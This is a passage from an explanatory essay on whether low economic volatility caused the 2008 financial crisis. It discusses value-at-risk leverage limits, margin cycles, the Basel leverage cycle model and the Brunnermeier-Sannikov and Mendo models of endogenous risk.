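Many economists explain the borrowing without reference to low volatility. One explanation is foreign savings. China, the oil exporters and other countries were saving more than they invested at home, and much of the surplus went into American bonds. Bernanke made this argument in 2005, calling the surplus a "global saving glut". It helps to explain why long-term interest rates barely rose between 2004 and 2006, although the Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate from 1% to 5.25%. Low interest rates can encourage people to borrow more, whatever they think about risk. It is less clear why low rates would narrow the gap between the rates on safe and risky loans, unless investors earned so little on safe assets that they bought riskier ones.

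Another explanation for the crisis is that lenders sold their mortgages on to investors, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers could repay. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), house prices began to fall steeply in 2006 and defaults rose sharply from 2007. GAO found that 5% of the active subprime loans from 2003 were in foreclosure, compared with 16% of those from 2006. Part of the difference reflects worse lending, but families who bought in 2006 also faced falling prices almost immediately, while those who bought in 2003 had a few years of rising prices first.

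The commission itself stressed weak regulation as the explanation. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports the commission's view that people ignored or discounted warning signs. The rules did have large gaps. A bank could hold the same equity against a risky mortgage as against a sound one, and no regulator was clearly responsible for watching leverage across the whole system.

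The most famous charge against the regulators is weaker. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises broker-dealers, let the largest ones use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and critics have blamed this decision for the rise in leverage. There is little sign that the rule started the increase, though it may have failed to stop it. GAO looked at four of the five firms and found that three had been more highly leveraged in 1998 than they were in 2006. The commission's staff also said that the firms had generally not used the new freedom to take larger positions.

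Finally, credit rating agencies gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. One explanation is that the agencies had an incentive to rate the securities too highly, since the sellers paid for the ratings. This explanation doesn't depend on low volatility, but it overlaps with the volatility paradox because the ratings were easier to believe when American house prices had not fallen nationwide for decades. Most Wall Street analysts thought a large national fall was almost impossible, according to research that Chernenko and his colleagues cite.

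### What separates the explanations

The timing is evidence against the long calm in output as a main cause of the crisis, since the calm began in 1984 and the worst mortgage lending came about twenty years later. A follower of Minsky could answer that confidence grows slowly, but that explanation would fit almost any delay. Foreign savings, the new mortgage securities and the short calm in financial markets all arrived much closer to the crisis, so it is difficult to separate their effects by timing alone.

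Stock and Watson's *Has the Business Cycle Changed?* (2003) found that output had also become less volatile in the other large rich economies, though not all at the same time. Canada was one of them, and it could borrow from the same foreign savers as the United States, yet no Canadian bank failed in 2008. This suggests that neither calm nor cheap credit was enough to produce a banking crisis, and that differences in housing finance and regulation probably mattered a great deal.

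Even if calm had little to do with the bad mortgages, it could still have made the crisis more severe if fire sales drove prices down. The people GAO interviewed disagreed about whether they did. Officials at two securities firms said that lenders' demands for more collateral had forced sales and set off downward price spirals. Federal Reserve staff and officials at one bank thought that some securities had hardly been sold at all, and that their falling prices came from valuation models. Others argued that prices were falling back to what the securities were worth. GAO did not think it was possible to say which of these explanations mattered most.

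The calm was probably a cause of the crisis, but not the main one. It made some investors too comfortable with mortgage securities and led risk models to produce reassuringly low estimates. It does not explain why so much of the money went into American housing, or why lenders made loans that borrowers plainly could not afford. Nobody has measured how much smaller the crisis would have been after a more volatile decade, and a single crisis with so many simultaneous causes is unlikely to provide enough evidence to do so.

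### Did the moderation end in 2008?

US output fell by about 4% in the year to mid-2009. If annual growth followed a bell curve with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, a year that bad would occur less than once in 100,000 years. It would have been natural to conclude that the Great Moderation was over.

Later data suggest that the Great Moderation did not disappear with the crisis. In quarterly US figures that start in 1875 and continue past the crisis, standard tests find breaks in volatility around 1946 and 1984, and the moderation is still present. The 1984 break comes entirely from expansions, which became steadier, while recessions did not change in the same way. This is a problem for anyone who uses the overall standard deviation to judge how bad the next recession could be, because the decline in volatility came from expansions.

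The pandemic makes the years after 2020 difficult to interpret. Output fell by nearly 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by nearly 8% in the third, and these two quarters dominate any standard deviation that includes them. The shock came from a virus and the attempts to contain it rather than from leverage, so it is weak evidence on whether the calm of the 2010s had made the financial system fragile. Quarterly growth returned to roughly its earlier range after the economy reopened.

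Inflation was a more serious test of Bernanke's optimism. US consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest rate in about four decades. The Federal Reserve was slow to react, but it then raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5%, and by mid-2023 inflation was down to about 3% without a recession. Policymakers had not forgotten the 1970s, but they had been confident enough to let inflation rise a long way before they acted.

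## How do risk limits turn low volatility into more borrowing?

Calm markets can lead banks to borrow more even if nobody at the bank becomes overconfident. Suppose a bank holds just enough equity to cover its value-at-risk (VaR). When measured volatility falls, VaR falls with it, and the same equity supports more borrowing. When volatility rises again, the bank has to sell assets.

### The leverage that a VaR limit allows

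Assume that the returns on a bank's assets over some period follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Returns fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average about 1% of the time, so the bank's VaR at the 99% level is 2.33 × σ × assets. (The 2.33 is the normal quantile for 99%.) If the bank must hold at least this much equity, then

maximum leverage = assets / equity = 1 / (σ × 2.33)

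If volatility over the period falls from 2% to 1%, the maximum ratio of assets to equity rises from about 21 to about 43. A bank with equity of 100 can then hold assets of about 4,300, up from about 2,150.

Suppose the bank borrows up to its limit while volatility is 1%, and volatility then returns to 2%. The bank has not lost any money, but it can again hold only 2,150 of assets, so it must sell half its assets. In practice it will probably have lost some money too, because volatility tends to rise when prices fall. If prices have also dropped by 1%, the bank has lost 43, and its remaining equity of 57 supports only about 1,225 of assets, so it has to sell about 71% of its portfolio.

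The rule is meant to keep the bank's chance of failure constant, at 1% per period in this example. That works only if the volatility estimate is right. If the bank estimates 1% when the true figure is 2%, the chance of a price fall large enough to wipe out its equity (2.33% or more) is about 12% per period.

Real markets produce more extreme losses than a bell curve would. *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (Ioffredi, Marmi and Tanzi, 2026) derives a leverage limit without assuming a bell curve. This limit is the square root of the permitted probability of failure, divided by σ, and it is much stricter than the bell-curve limit. But halving volatility still doubles the permitted leverage. At a failure probability of 1%, the limit is 5 when volatility is 2% and 10 when volatility is 1%. Regulators could also replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in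 the worst cases, but *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) points out that this measure has the same problem.

### Do banks behave this way?

Economists call leverage procyclical if it rises when measured risk falls, and vice versa. In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2008), Adrian and Shin found that leverage was strongly procyclical at financial firms that value their assets at current market prices. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), they asked whether VaR could explain this pattern. They used VaR figures published by eight large American banks, including the five investment banks whose leverage rose before the crisis.

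During the crisis, VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its earlier standard deviation. The banks responded by cutting their leverage sharply between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed, as we would expect if they were trying to keep their equity in line with their VaR. They adjusted mainly by changing how much they borrowed. Across all American broker-dealers from 1990 to 2012, debt rose or fell almost dollar for dollar with assets, and equity hardly moved.

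If banks followed the rule exactly, a 1% fall in VaR per dollar of assets would go with a 1% rise in leverage. For the five investment banks, Adrian and Shin estimated a rise of only 0.38% to 0.48% over the whole period. At that rate, halving measured risk would raise leverage by 30% to 40%, instead of doubling it. The response was close to one for one in the crisis quarters, so there is stronger evidence for forced selling during a panic than for extra borrowing when markets are calm.

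Even this weaker relationship may be partly arithmetic, because total assets are in the numerator of leverage and the denominator of VaR per dollar of assets. If a bank bought more assets with borrowed money while its reported VaR and equity stayed the same, its leverage would rise and its VaR per dollar of assets would fall, even if the bank ignored VaR. But leverage also tended to fall when the cost of insuring against the banks' default rose (a correlation of −0.52). That cost is not calculated from the banks' assets, which suggests that the relationship is not only arithmetic.

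The result also depends on measuring leverage with the equity in a bank's accounts. Measured with the bank's stock-market value instead, leverage rises in a downturn, because share prices fall faster than debt. Adrian and Shin prefer the accounting measure because they are studying how much banks lend, not how much banks are worth. *On the Scale of Financial Intermediaries* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Shin, 2019) supports this choice with evidence that leverage based on share prices mostly reflects how investors value banks. It also finds that banks and broker-dealers grew more slowly after 2008, so the earlier figures may overstate how much these firms would expand in a calm period now.

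Regulators can impose a VaR limit, but lenders may impose much the same limit themselves. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, included a VaR limit, and the large American investment banks adopted the agreement in 2004, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Lenders have their own reason to limit a bank's borrowing. A bank's owners keep the gains from a gamble, while its lenders bear any losses beyond the bank's equity, so a bank with a lot of debt is tempted to buy risky assets with poor expected returns. In Adrian and Shin's model, lenders offer only as much credit as leaves the bank preferring sound assets. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, this gives the bank the same chance of failure in booms and in busts, which is the VaR rule. If the model is right, repealing the regulation would not end procyclical leverage.

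### Lenders ask for less in calm times

In *Managing the Leverage Cycle*, the economist John Geanakoplos gives a related explanation that focuses on lenders. When someone borrows against an asset, the lender sets an interest rate and a margin, the share of the price that the buyer must pay with their own money. A margin of 20% allows leverage of 5. Geanakoplos argues that lenders set the margin according to how nervous they are about being repaid, so they require smaller margins when markets are less volatile.

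He had unusually good data on this because he had helped start Ellington Capital Management, a hedge fund that invested in mortgage securities and recorded the margins banks offered it. The table gives the average margin on securities with the highest credit rating.

| Date | Margin | Leverage it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | 10% | 10 |
| Late 1998 | 40% | 2.5 |
| A few months later | 10% | 10 |
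| 2006 | 5% | 20 |
| 2008 | 70% | 1.4 |

These are one fund's records, and part of the jump in 2008 came from securities that lenders had stopped accepting as collateral. Even so, the swings are very large. Lenders relaxed within a few months of the 1998 crisis, although Minsky thought that the memory of a crisis could keep people cautious for years.

Lower margins push up prices because people disagree about what an asset is worth. If nobody can borrow, it takes many people to buy the whole supply, and the price has to be low enough to attract the least enthusiastic of them. If buyers can borrow heavily, a few enthusiasts can buy everything, and the price reflects their opinion. Geanakoplos calculated that in 2006, buyers needed only about $150 billion of their own money, roughly the combined wealth of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett at the time, to hold $2.5 trillion of the mortgage securities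 that later collapsed.

According to Geanakoplos, every crash of this kind has the same three elements. Bad news, such as a bank's sudden announcement of a large loss, makes people less certain about the future. Lenders then raise their margins. The enthusiasts, who had borrowed the most, lose the most money. Higher margins force them into a fire sale, which makes lenders more nervous still and eventually leaves the price dependent on people who never much wanted the asset.

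Geanakoplos attributes the rise in leverage before 2007 partly to the long calm and partly to the packaging of loans into securities, which made lenders feel safer. His charts do not separate these two effects. They show that margins and prices moved together, which could mean that easier borrowing raised prices or that rising prices led lenders to accept smaller down payments. American house prices and mortgage leverage peaked in the same quarter of 2006, so the timing does not show which caused the other.

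### Competition raises leverage too

Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, simulated a market in which leverage rises in good times even though no fund changes its strategy. Ten funds buy an asset when it is cheap, and some borrow more aggressively than others. As long as nothing goes wrong, the aggressive funds earn more, so investors move their money into them. Average leverage rises until a crash ruins the most aggressive funds, then the process starts again. Vercelli saw much the same competitive pressure in Minsky's theory.

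These funds steady the market when they don't borrow, because they buy when the price falls. If they borrow, they can do this only until they reach the maximum leverage their lenders allow. Any further fall in the price then forces them to sell an asset they think is a bargain. The crashes in the simulation usually followed ordinary shocks, which did damage only because many funds were already at their limits.

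Thurner and colleagues then let the lenders lower the maximum leverage whenever recent volatility had been high. The adjusted limit was never looser than the fixed limit they compared it with, yet it caused more defaults when the maximum leverage was between about 7 and 15. The lenders were tightening their limits for every fund at once, when prices were already falling.

### The Basel leverage cycle

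In that market, funds reach their limits only occasionally. Aymanns and colleagues studied what happens when investors always borrow as much as their risk limit allows. Their model has one risky asset and two investors. The bank stands for everyone who borrows up to a risk limit, and the fund, which does not borrow, stands for the rest of the market. An outside lender gives the bank as much credit as it wants. Each round represents about five weeks and has five steps:

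1. The bank updates its estimate of volatility. The new estimate of the variance (the square of volatility) is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the latest squared price change, suitably scaled.
2. The bank sets a target for leverage that is roughly inversely proportional to its estimate of volatility, as under a VaR limit.
3. The bank borrows and buys, or sells and repays debt, to close 95% of the gap between its current assets and its target. It also pays dividends or raises money to keep its equity near a fixed level.
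4. The fund buys more of the asset if the price is below the asset's underlying value and less if the price is above it. Random outside shocks also affect how much it buys, and large shocks tend to come in clusters.
5. The price moves until the bank and the fund together want to hold exactly the available supply.

The new price then enters the bank's next estimate of volatility. The 95% weight gives this estimate a memory of about two years. A price change from two years ago has a little over a third of its original influence, and one from ten years ago has less than 1%. Aymanns and colleagues took the two-year figure from risk managers' usual practice.

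If the bank is tiny, its trades do not move the price, which stays near the asset's underlying value. If the bank is large, the price and the bank's leverage rise slowly together and then crash. This happens about every 15 years even without outside shocks, so the risk comes entirely from within the system. With shocks, the cycle becomes irregular and takes about 10 years. Aymanns and colleagues call it the Basel leverage cycle, though they note that it could arise without regulation if banks' own risk managers used the same rule.

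The cycle starts just after a crash, when the bank's estimate of volatility is high and its leverage is low. As the crash counts for less in the estimate, the bank's leverage target rises, and it borrows to buy more. Its buying raises the price gradually, and these small price changes lower the estimate further, which lets the bank borrow more. The bank takes the calm as a sign of safety, although its own steady buying produces some of that calm.

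High leverage then makes the bank very sensitive to small changes in volatility. Under the VaR formula, a rise in volatility from 4% to 4.5% lowers maximum leverage from about 10.7 to 9.6. The same half-point rise from 1% to 1.5% lowers it from about 43 to 29. So late in the boom, even a small disturbance forces the bank to sell a large share of its assets. The sales lower the price, which raises the estimate of volatility, and the bank has to sell again. The crash ends when the asset is so cheap that the fund buys heavily.

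This is the strong form of the volatility paradox, with a rule about borrowing in place of the growing confidence that Minsky described. The rule is an assumption, as in the models inspired by Minsky, but some evidence supports it, since banks report VaR and adjust their leverage to it at least partly.

### Three regions, and the benefit of moving slowly

How the market behaves depends mostly on the bank's leverage. Aymanns and colleagues found three regions:

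- **Low leverage:** without outside shocks, the market always settles down, with the price at the asset's underlying value.
- **Higher leverage:** the market goes through booms and crashes but never leaves a certain range. The cycles are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until they change the whole path, so it is difficult to predict when a crash will come.
- **Very high leverage:** the price runs away towards infinity or falls to zero. No real market could do this, so it is best to read this region as the point where the model breaks down.

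A reversed rule, under which the bank borrows less when volatility is low and more when it is high, creates its own loop. (The countercyclical capital rules that regulators use respond to credit growth instead.) Rising volatility leads the bank to buy, its purchases push up both the price and volatility, and it buys again. Under the reversed rule, the market in the model usually went straight from the first region to the third. Aymanns and Farmer had been more optimistic, finding in an earlier version of the model that reversed rules could raise the leverage at which the market becomes unstable. The case for such a rule therefore depends on details of the model that are hard to check against real markets.

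Aymanns and colleagues got better results when they made the bank move more gradually towards its target, which kept the market stable at much higher leverage. If the bank sells slowly, each sale moves the price less, and its estimate of volatility jumps less. In the extreme case, a bank that never adjusts its balance sheet cannot set off the loop. Slowing only the cuts in leverage also helped, even when the bank could increase its leverage as quickly as before.

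However, the model leaves out the main reason to sell quickly, which is that waiting may bankrupt the bank. The bank in the model cannot default, and its lender never demands repayment. Real lenders might not wait, judging by the margins they required in 2008. Even if a regulator told banks to sell slowly, they could still have to sell quickly because their short-term loans had run out.

Ioffredi and colleagues studied a related model and found that leverage becomes less stable when banks give more weight to recent prices. When one of the two banks was much larger, its memory of past prices determined how both behaved. If the large bank's leverage was chaotic, the small bank's moved irregularly too, even if the small bank had a long memory. A small bank therefore can't protect itself from the cycle just by using a longer price history.

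### How much the model explains

The 10-to-15-year cycle looks a lot like the Great Moderation and the crash that followed. Aymanns and colleagues suggest that VaR-style limits could have caused both, with the housing collapse only as the trigger, though they call this only suggestive. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. They chose the bank's size and appetite for risk so that prices would roughly halve in a crash and the cycle would last about ten years, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction. The length of the cycle also depends strongly on the bank's memory.

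The same choices gave the bank leverage of about 6, while real banks had about 20, a gap Aymanns and colleagues call a clear weakness. They suggest real banks hedge, holding some positions that gain when others lose, so leverage of 20 may be less risky than it would be with a single asset. That is plausible, but it means the model's figures for safe and unsafe leverage do not apply to real banks.

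Results from other models differ on whether VaR limits always make things worse. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* describes an economy in which the limits amplify shocks by making bank loans more expensive in bad times. In some circumstances, though, the limits soften the effect of changing default rates on banks' balance sheets.

### When risk-sensitive limits are the better policy

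Banks should still pay attention to volatility. Turbulence tends to last for a while, so a bank that cuts its leverage after a turbulent month is usually responding to a real danger. The problem is how its asset sales affect everyone else, though a small bank's sales have almost no effect.

Aymanns and colleagues tested this for three markets. They compared rules that all gave the bank the same average leverage, 5.8, and looked for the one with the smallest average loss in the worst periods.

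| Bank's assets compared with the fund's | Outside shocks | Best rule | Effect on target leverage of halving volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Strongly clustered | Full VaR-style limit | Doubles |
| 10% | Less clustered | Mild response | Rises by about a third |
| 27% | Less clustered | Nearly constant leverage | Almost none |

The usual VaR-style limit was best when the bank was small and outside shocks were large and clustered. Low leverage also favours it, because the bank's influence on the price depends on both its leverage and its size. The larger the bank, the less its leverage should have responded to volatility. The first two markets differ in both the bank's size and the shocks, so comparing them does not show which mattered more. Only the bank's size changed between the second and third.

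A regulator therefore needs to know how much of the market belongs to investors who borrow up to a risk limit, and measured volatility does not reveal this. Adrian and Shin estimated that the investment banks, on average, raised leverage by 30% to 40% when measured risk halved, which is close to the best rule for the middle market. The match is probably a coincidence, and it is not very comforting, because in the crisis, when the banks were all selling together, their response was much closer to the full VaR rule, which in the model suits only a bank too small to move prices.

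## Do crises persist when everyone understands the risk?

Brunnermeier and Sannikov studied an economy in which crises occur even though everyone knows how large the outside shocks are and how far prices could fall. Crises occur there even if the shocks are tiny. The bank in the Basel leverage cycle follows a fixed rule and takes calm as a sign of safety, but nobody in this economy is overconfident or has to obey a value-at-risk limit.

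### Experts and households

In the model, all output comes from capital, such as machines and buildings, which either experts or households can own. Experts represent banks and the skilled firms they finance. In the main example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output a year if an expert owns it and 0.07 if a household does, so output is highest when experts own all the capital. But experts cannot raise money by selling shares, because outside shareholders would worry that managers with too little of their own money at stake might divert the firm's assets. Experts can only borrow from households, at 5% a year, so all losses on their capital come out of their own equity.

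The price of capital depends on who can afford to buy it. A unit would cost 1.2 if experts could always own all the capital, and 0.8 if households had to own it all forever. News about capital's future productivity also changes its value. This exogenous risk is constant, with a standard deviation, σ, of 10% a year in the main example.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov describe the state of the economy with a single number, the experts' share of wealth:

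η = experts' equity / value of all capital

When η is high, experts own all the capital. When losses push η below a certain point, they sell some of it to households, who use it less productively. The economy is then in a crisis, with some of its capital misallocated. Such a crisis is milder than a banking crisis because no expert in the basic model ever defaults. Prices don't jump suddenly, so an expert always has time to sell and repay.

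Falling prices make a shock larger than it was at first. Let ψ be the share of capital that experts own, so that their leverage is ψ/η, and suppose bad news wipes out 1% of the capital:

1. The experts' equity falls by ψ/η percent. At leverage of 4, it falls by 4%.
2. Their share of wealth falls by ψ/η − 1 percent, or 3% here, because total wealth has shrunk too.
3. Experts can now afford less capital, so its price falls by φ percent.
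4. The lower price is a further loss for the experts, and the loop repeats. Each round is φ times as large as the one before.

The size of φ depends on how much experts have borrowed and how sensitive the price is to their wealth:

φ = (ψ − η) × q′(η) / q(η)

Here q(η) is the price of capital, and q′(η) is how steeply it rises with the experts' share of wealth. The rounds add up to 1 + φ + φ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − φ). Total volatility is therefore σ/(1 − φ), of which σφ/(1 − φ) is endogenous. In the main example, φ peaks at about 0.4. A 1% loss of capital then becomes a 1.67% loss, and experts with leverage of 4 lose 6.7% of their equity instead of 4%.

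### Why experts keep a thin cushion

Experts could avoid most crises by keeping more equity, but they don't because they are slightly impatient. They discount the future at 6% a year and can borrow at 5%, so they would rather spend their profits and finance their capital with debt. They still want some equity in case of a crisis, when capital is cheap and earns a high return.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov use θ for the value to an expert of one more dollar of equity. While θ is above 1, experts keep all their profits. As their equity grows, a crisis becomes less likely and θ falls. When θ reaches 1, a dollar in the business is worth no more than a dollar spent, and experts pay out any further profit. The economy spends most of its time near this point, called η*.

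At η*, experts can absorb a small loss by paying out less, so they don't have to sell anything. The price therefore does not react, φ is zero, and volatility is just σ.

When exogenous risk (σ) is lower, the same amount of equity can absorb more bad shocks, so experts start paying out sooner. With exogenous risk of 10%, their equity in normal times is 47% of their assets, for leverage of 2.1. At 1%, equity is only 16% of assets and leverage is 6.4. At 0.1%, leverage is about 10.

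Experts are still much more careful than Bookstaber's investor, who would raise leverage a hundredfold if volatility fell to a hundredth, because they know that fire sales could cost them far more than the outside shocks. Even with exogenous risk of 0.01%, they keep equity equal to about 9% of their assets, although they would keep none if there were no shocks.

This caution can't eliminate crises, because the risk of a crisis motivates it. If experts kept so much equity that fire sales never happened, they would have no reason to hold money back for one, and each would pay out more. If the others borrow heavily, an individual expert has more reason to be careful. The economy settles between these extremes. Each expert is also too small to affect the price of capital, so none takes into account that a larger cushion would protect everyone else.

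### What happens as exogenous risk falls

Brunnermeier and Sannikov solved the model for several levels of exogenous risk. The interest rates appear to be annual, so the times in the last row are in years.

| Exogenous risk (σ) | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.36% | 6.33% |
| Highest endogenous risk divided by σ | 0.66 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 63.2 |
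| Share of time with some capital misallocated | 14.16% | 6.8% | 3.35% | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| Share of time with households owning over half the capital | 6.74% | 2.15% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Expected time from normal conditions to a crisis | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

In this model, lower exogenous risk usually makes the financial system safer by the most natural measure, the share of time spent in crisis, although people often cite the model for the opposite claim. Crises take up 14% of the time in the riskiest economy and about 3% in the safest ones, and deep crises become much rarer. But crises never disappear, and between the second column and the last, exogenous risk falls to a fiftieth of its level while the time in crisis only halves.

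This supports the weak form of the volatility paradox, at least when exogenous risk is already fairly low. When exogenous risk halves from 10% to 5%, however, the time in crisis falls by slightly more than half, so even the weak form fails.

The highest endogenous risk hardly changes, so measured volatility is a poor guide to what a crisis would be like. In the first economy, volatility is 10% in normal times and can rise to about 16.6%. In the last, it is 0.1% in normal times and can rise to about 6.4%, which is a lower peak but about 64 times the normal level.

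Some measures do get worse. Crises start after about 3 years in the last economy, compared with 32 in the second, because the experts' cushion has become so thin. They must usually be brief, since the economy spends no more of its time in crisis than before. The economy has become less stable if we count crises, but it may have become more stable if we add up the damage from misallocated capital.

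The size of the fall in risk also matters. Output in the model is roughly as volatile as capital, and Stock and Watson put the volatility of US growth at 2.7 percentage points before the Great Moderation and 1.6 during it. Both figures lie between the 5% and 1% columns, where crises take up somewhat less time and arrive only slightly sooner as risk falls. If the main example described the United States well, a fall in volatility of that size would not have had a dramatic effect.

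Two other results give the strong form more support. Brunnermeier and Sannikov solved a version in which people dislike risk more, and endogenous risk peaked higher when exogenous risk (σ) was 5% than when it was 10%. They also proved that in the deepest crises, the volatility of the experts' share of wealth is roughly proportional to 1/σ, so halving exogenous risk roughly doubles that volatility. However, economies with low exogenous risk rarely get into such deep crises.

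Diversification also seems to offer more protection in a calm economy than it really does. Suppose each asset has a standard deviation of 10% from its own risks, plus a shared exogenous risk of 1%. In normal times, the correlation between any two assets is about 0.01, so an investor who spreads money across many of them seems almost perfectly safe. At the worst point of a crisis, the correlation rises to about 0.36 because experts are selling all the assets at once.

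Each column is a separate economy with its own fixed exogenous risk, so these figures don't show what happens as a calm period goes on. Within any one of these economies, experts earn profits in good years, which raises their share of wealth towards η*, lowers their leverage and moves the economy further from a crisis. Once they reach η*, they pay out any further profits, so twenty years of calm leave them no more fragile than two. In Minsky's account, by contrast, borrowers reduce their safety margins as the calm continues.

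Low volatility can even be a sign that things have gone badly. If the experts have lost nearly everything, households own most of the capital, and the price is so close to its floor of 0.8 that it has little room left to fall. Volatility is then low again, and the economy can stay there for a long time.

### Why illiquid assets matter more than outside shocks

In the model, endogenous risk depends less on the size of the shocks than on how far the price of capital could fall. The price would be 1.2 if experts could always own all the capital and 0.8 if households had to own it all. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the gap between these prices the market illiquidity of capital. The gap is large when an asset is worth much less to anyone outside the industry. It is likely to be larger for a complicated mortgage security, which few buyers may understand, than for a government bond, which is worth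 about the same to almost any owner.

To test this, they made households less productive. When a unit of capital produces 0.04 units of output for a household instead of 0.07, the floor price drops from 0.8 to about 0.67. Peak endogenous risk rises considerably, even though the outside shocks are no larger.

The floor affects prices long before the economy reaches it, because nobody can be sure of a recovery. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, more bad news may arrive before the experts have rebuilt their equity. A household that buys capital today could see the price fall all the way to the floor, so it demands a large discount. In earlier models of this kind, the economy was certain to recover after a shock, so buyers knew that the price would return to normal. A much smaller discount was enough to attract them, and the price never fell very far. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota objected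 in 2000 that these models therefore could not produce large crises.

This also explains why making the shocks smaller does not make crises mild. Smaller shocks don't make capital more useful to households. The experts respond by keeping a thinner cushion, and once it is gone, the price of capital can fall almost as far as before.

### How better hedging can raise leverage

The shocks described so far hit all the experts at once. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also considered sudden losses that hit one expert at a time. If such a loss bankrupts the expert, lenders must pay to verify that the expert lost the capital rather than stole it. They pass the expected cost on to borrowers, and it rises with leverage.

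Borrowing costs that rise with leverage make the economy more stable, even though they make borrowing more expensive just when experts need it, because experts respond by keeping more equity in the first place. In one example, the interest rate rises by one percentage point for each unit of leverage above one, so an expert with leverage of 2 pays 6% instead of 5%. Leverage in normal times then falls from 2.1 to 1.4 when exogenous risk is 10%, and from 6.4 to 1.4 when it is 1%.

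The example also bears on the volatility paradox, because experts who face the borrowing cost hardly respond to calm. Their normal leverage is 1.40 when exogenous risk is 10% and 1.41 when it is 0.1%. Their tendency to borrow more in a safer world therefore depends heavily on borrowing being cheap, and the main example, where it costs nothing extra, is an extreme case.

Now suppose the experts can insure one another against their individual losses. In practice they might package loans into securities and sell parts of them to each other, or use credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The individual risks cancel out across the group, so bankruptcies stop and loans become cheap again. Leverage then returns to 2.1 or 6.4. Each expert is better protected against individual losses, but the group has less equity to absorb a shock that hits everyone, and insuring one another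 doesn't help when they all lose at the same time.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov cite work by Sebastian Di Tella showing that the instability would disappear if experts could pass all of their shared risk on to households. Passing on only part of the risk may not help much, because Brunnermeier and Sannikov expect experts who can operate with less equity to keep less of it. The conclusion about hedging therefore depends on experts keeping some of the shared risk. That seems realistic for 2008, when banks bore many of the losses on mortgage securities.

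Securitization still eliminates the expense of investigating bankruptcies, and Brunnermeier and Sannikov conclude that it would always make people better off if regulators also ensured that experts kept adequate cushions. Such rules are hard to design. In their model, making experts wait until they were slightly wealthier before paying out profits helped a little. Making them wait until they were much wealthier made crises less frequent but more severe, because prices rose higher in good times and had further to fall. Crude limits on leverage often did more harm than good, since they forced experts to give up capital in bad times.

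### Calm and rising leverage in one economy

A model can show the effects of a calm period only if its volatility changes over time. *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* (Mendo, 2020) models an economy of experts and households in which exogenous risk rises and falls. When it falls, the experts borrow more. This strengthens the feedback loop between losses and falling prices, but not by enough to outweigh the smaller shocks, so ordinary fluctuations shrink or stay the same.

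The economy does become more vulnerable to panics. In a panic, lenders fear that experts will be unable to repay. The fear comes true if the experts would be bankrupt at the price households would pay for all the capital. If that price is 0.8 and capital currently costs 1.0, a panic ruins experts whose leverage is above 5. If capital instead costs 1.1, a panic ruins those whose leverage is above about 3.7. Calm increases the danger by raising both the price of capital and the experts' leverage.

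People in Mendo's model know that panics can happen, but knowing this does not lower the price of capital. The risk of a panic makes capital less attractive to experts and households by the same amount, so the risk does not change who owns capital. The strong form of the volatility paradox can therefore occur without any mistaken beliefs. Calm makes the economy less able to survive a loss of confidence, though it does not cause the loss, which arrives at random.

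Adrian and Boyarchenko's model produces calm spells without changing the size of the outside shocks. Banks create new capital and pay for it by selling bonds to households. One kind of shock affects how productive capital is, and the other affects how eager households are to spend now rather than later. Banks face a value-at-risk-type limit and always borrow as much as it allows. In the main simulations, the limit allows leverage of 4 when volatility is 10% and 8 when it is 5%. Because volatility depends on the banks' wealth and leverage as well as on the shocks, it changes from month to month within a single economy.

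If the banks' equity falls below a set share of total wealth, they default on part of their debt. Households bear the loss and cut their spending, sometimes sharply. This resembles a banking crisis much more closely than the fire sales in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model do. Adrian and Boyarchenko ran 10,000 simulations and found that a default within six months was more likely when current volatility was low. The probabilities on their chart reach tens of percent, far too high for a real banking system, so only the direction of the relationship is informative.

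The direction of this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The banks are always at their limit, so low volatility always means high leverage. They also care only about immediate returns, unlike Brunnermeier and Sannikov's experts, who keep equity in reserve for a crisis. Adrian and Boyarchenko defend these assumptions as realistic, and report that a companion model gives similar results when the limit binds only some of the time. Even in the original model, leverage is an imperfect warning of default. In a simulated 70-year history, banks sometimes defaulted when their leverage was fairly low, and sometimes kept it high for long periods without defaulting.

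When Adrian and Boyarchenko gave the banks a fixed leverage limit instead of one that responded to volatility, the defaults stopped. The banks' share of wealth settled at a constant level, and they no longer amplified shocks. The 2015 revision of the paper adds that changes in households' demand for liquidity then had no effect on output. But growth was slower and capital was less valuable. Households could be better off with the limit that responded to volatility, despite the crises, and they did best when that limit was neither very loose nor very tight.

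The two models differ on when leverage is highest. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, experts have the highest leverage in a crisis, when their equity has shrunk, whereas in Adrian and Boyarchenko's, banks have the highest leverage when markets are calm. Adrian and Shin found that the data can support either pattern, depending on whether one measures equity from a bank's accounts or its share price.

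Real banks' behaviour before 2008 fits parts of both models. Adrian and Boyarchenko point out that banks paid out profits through dividends and share buybacks instead of building equity, much as the experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model do in good times.

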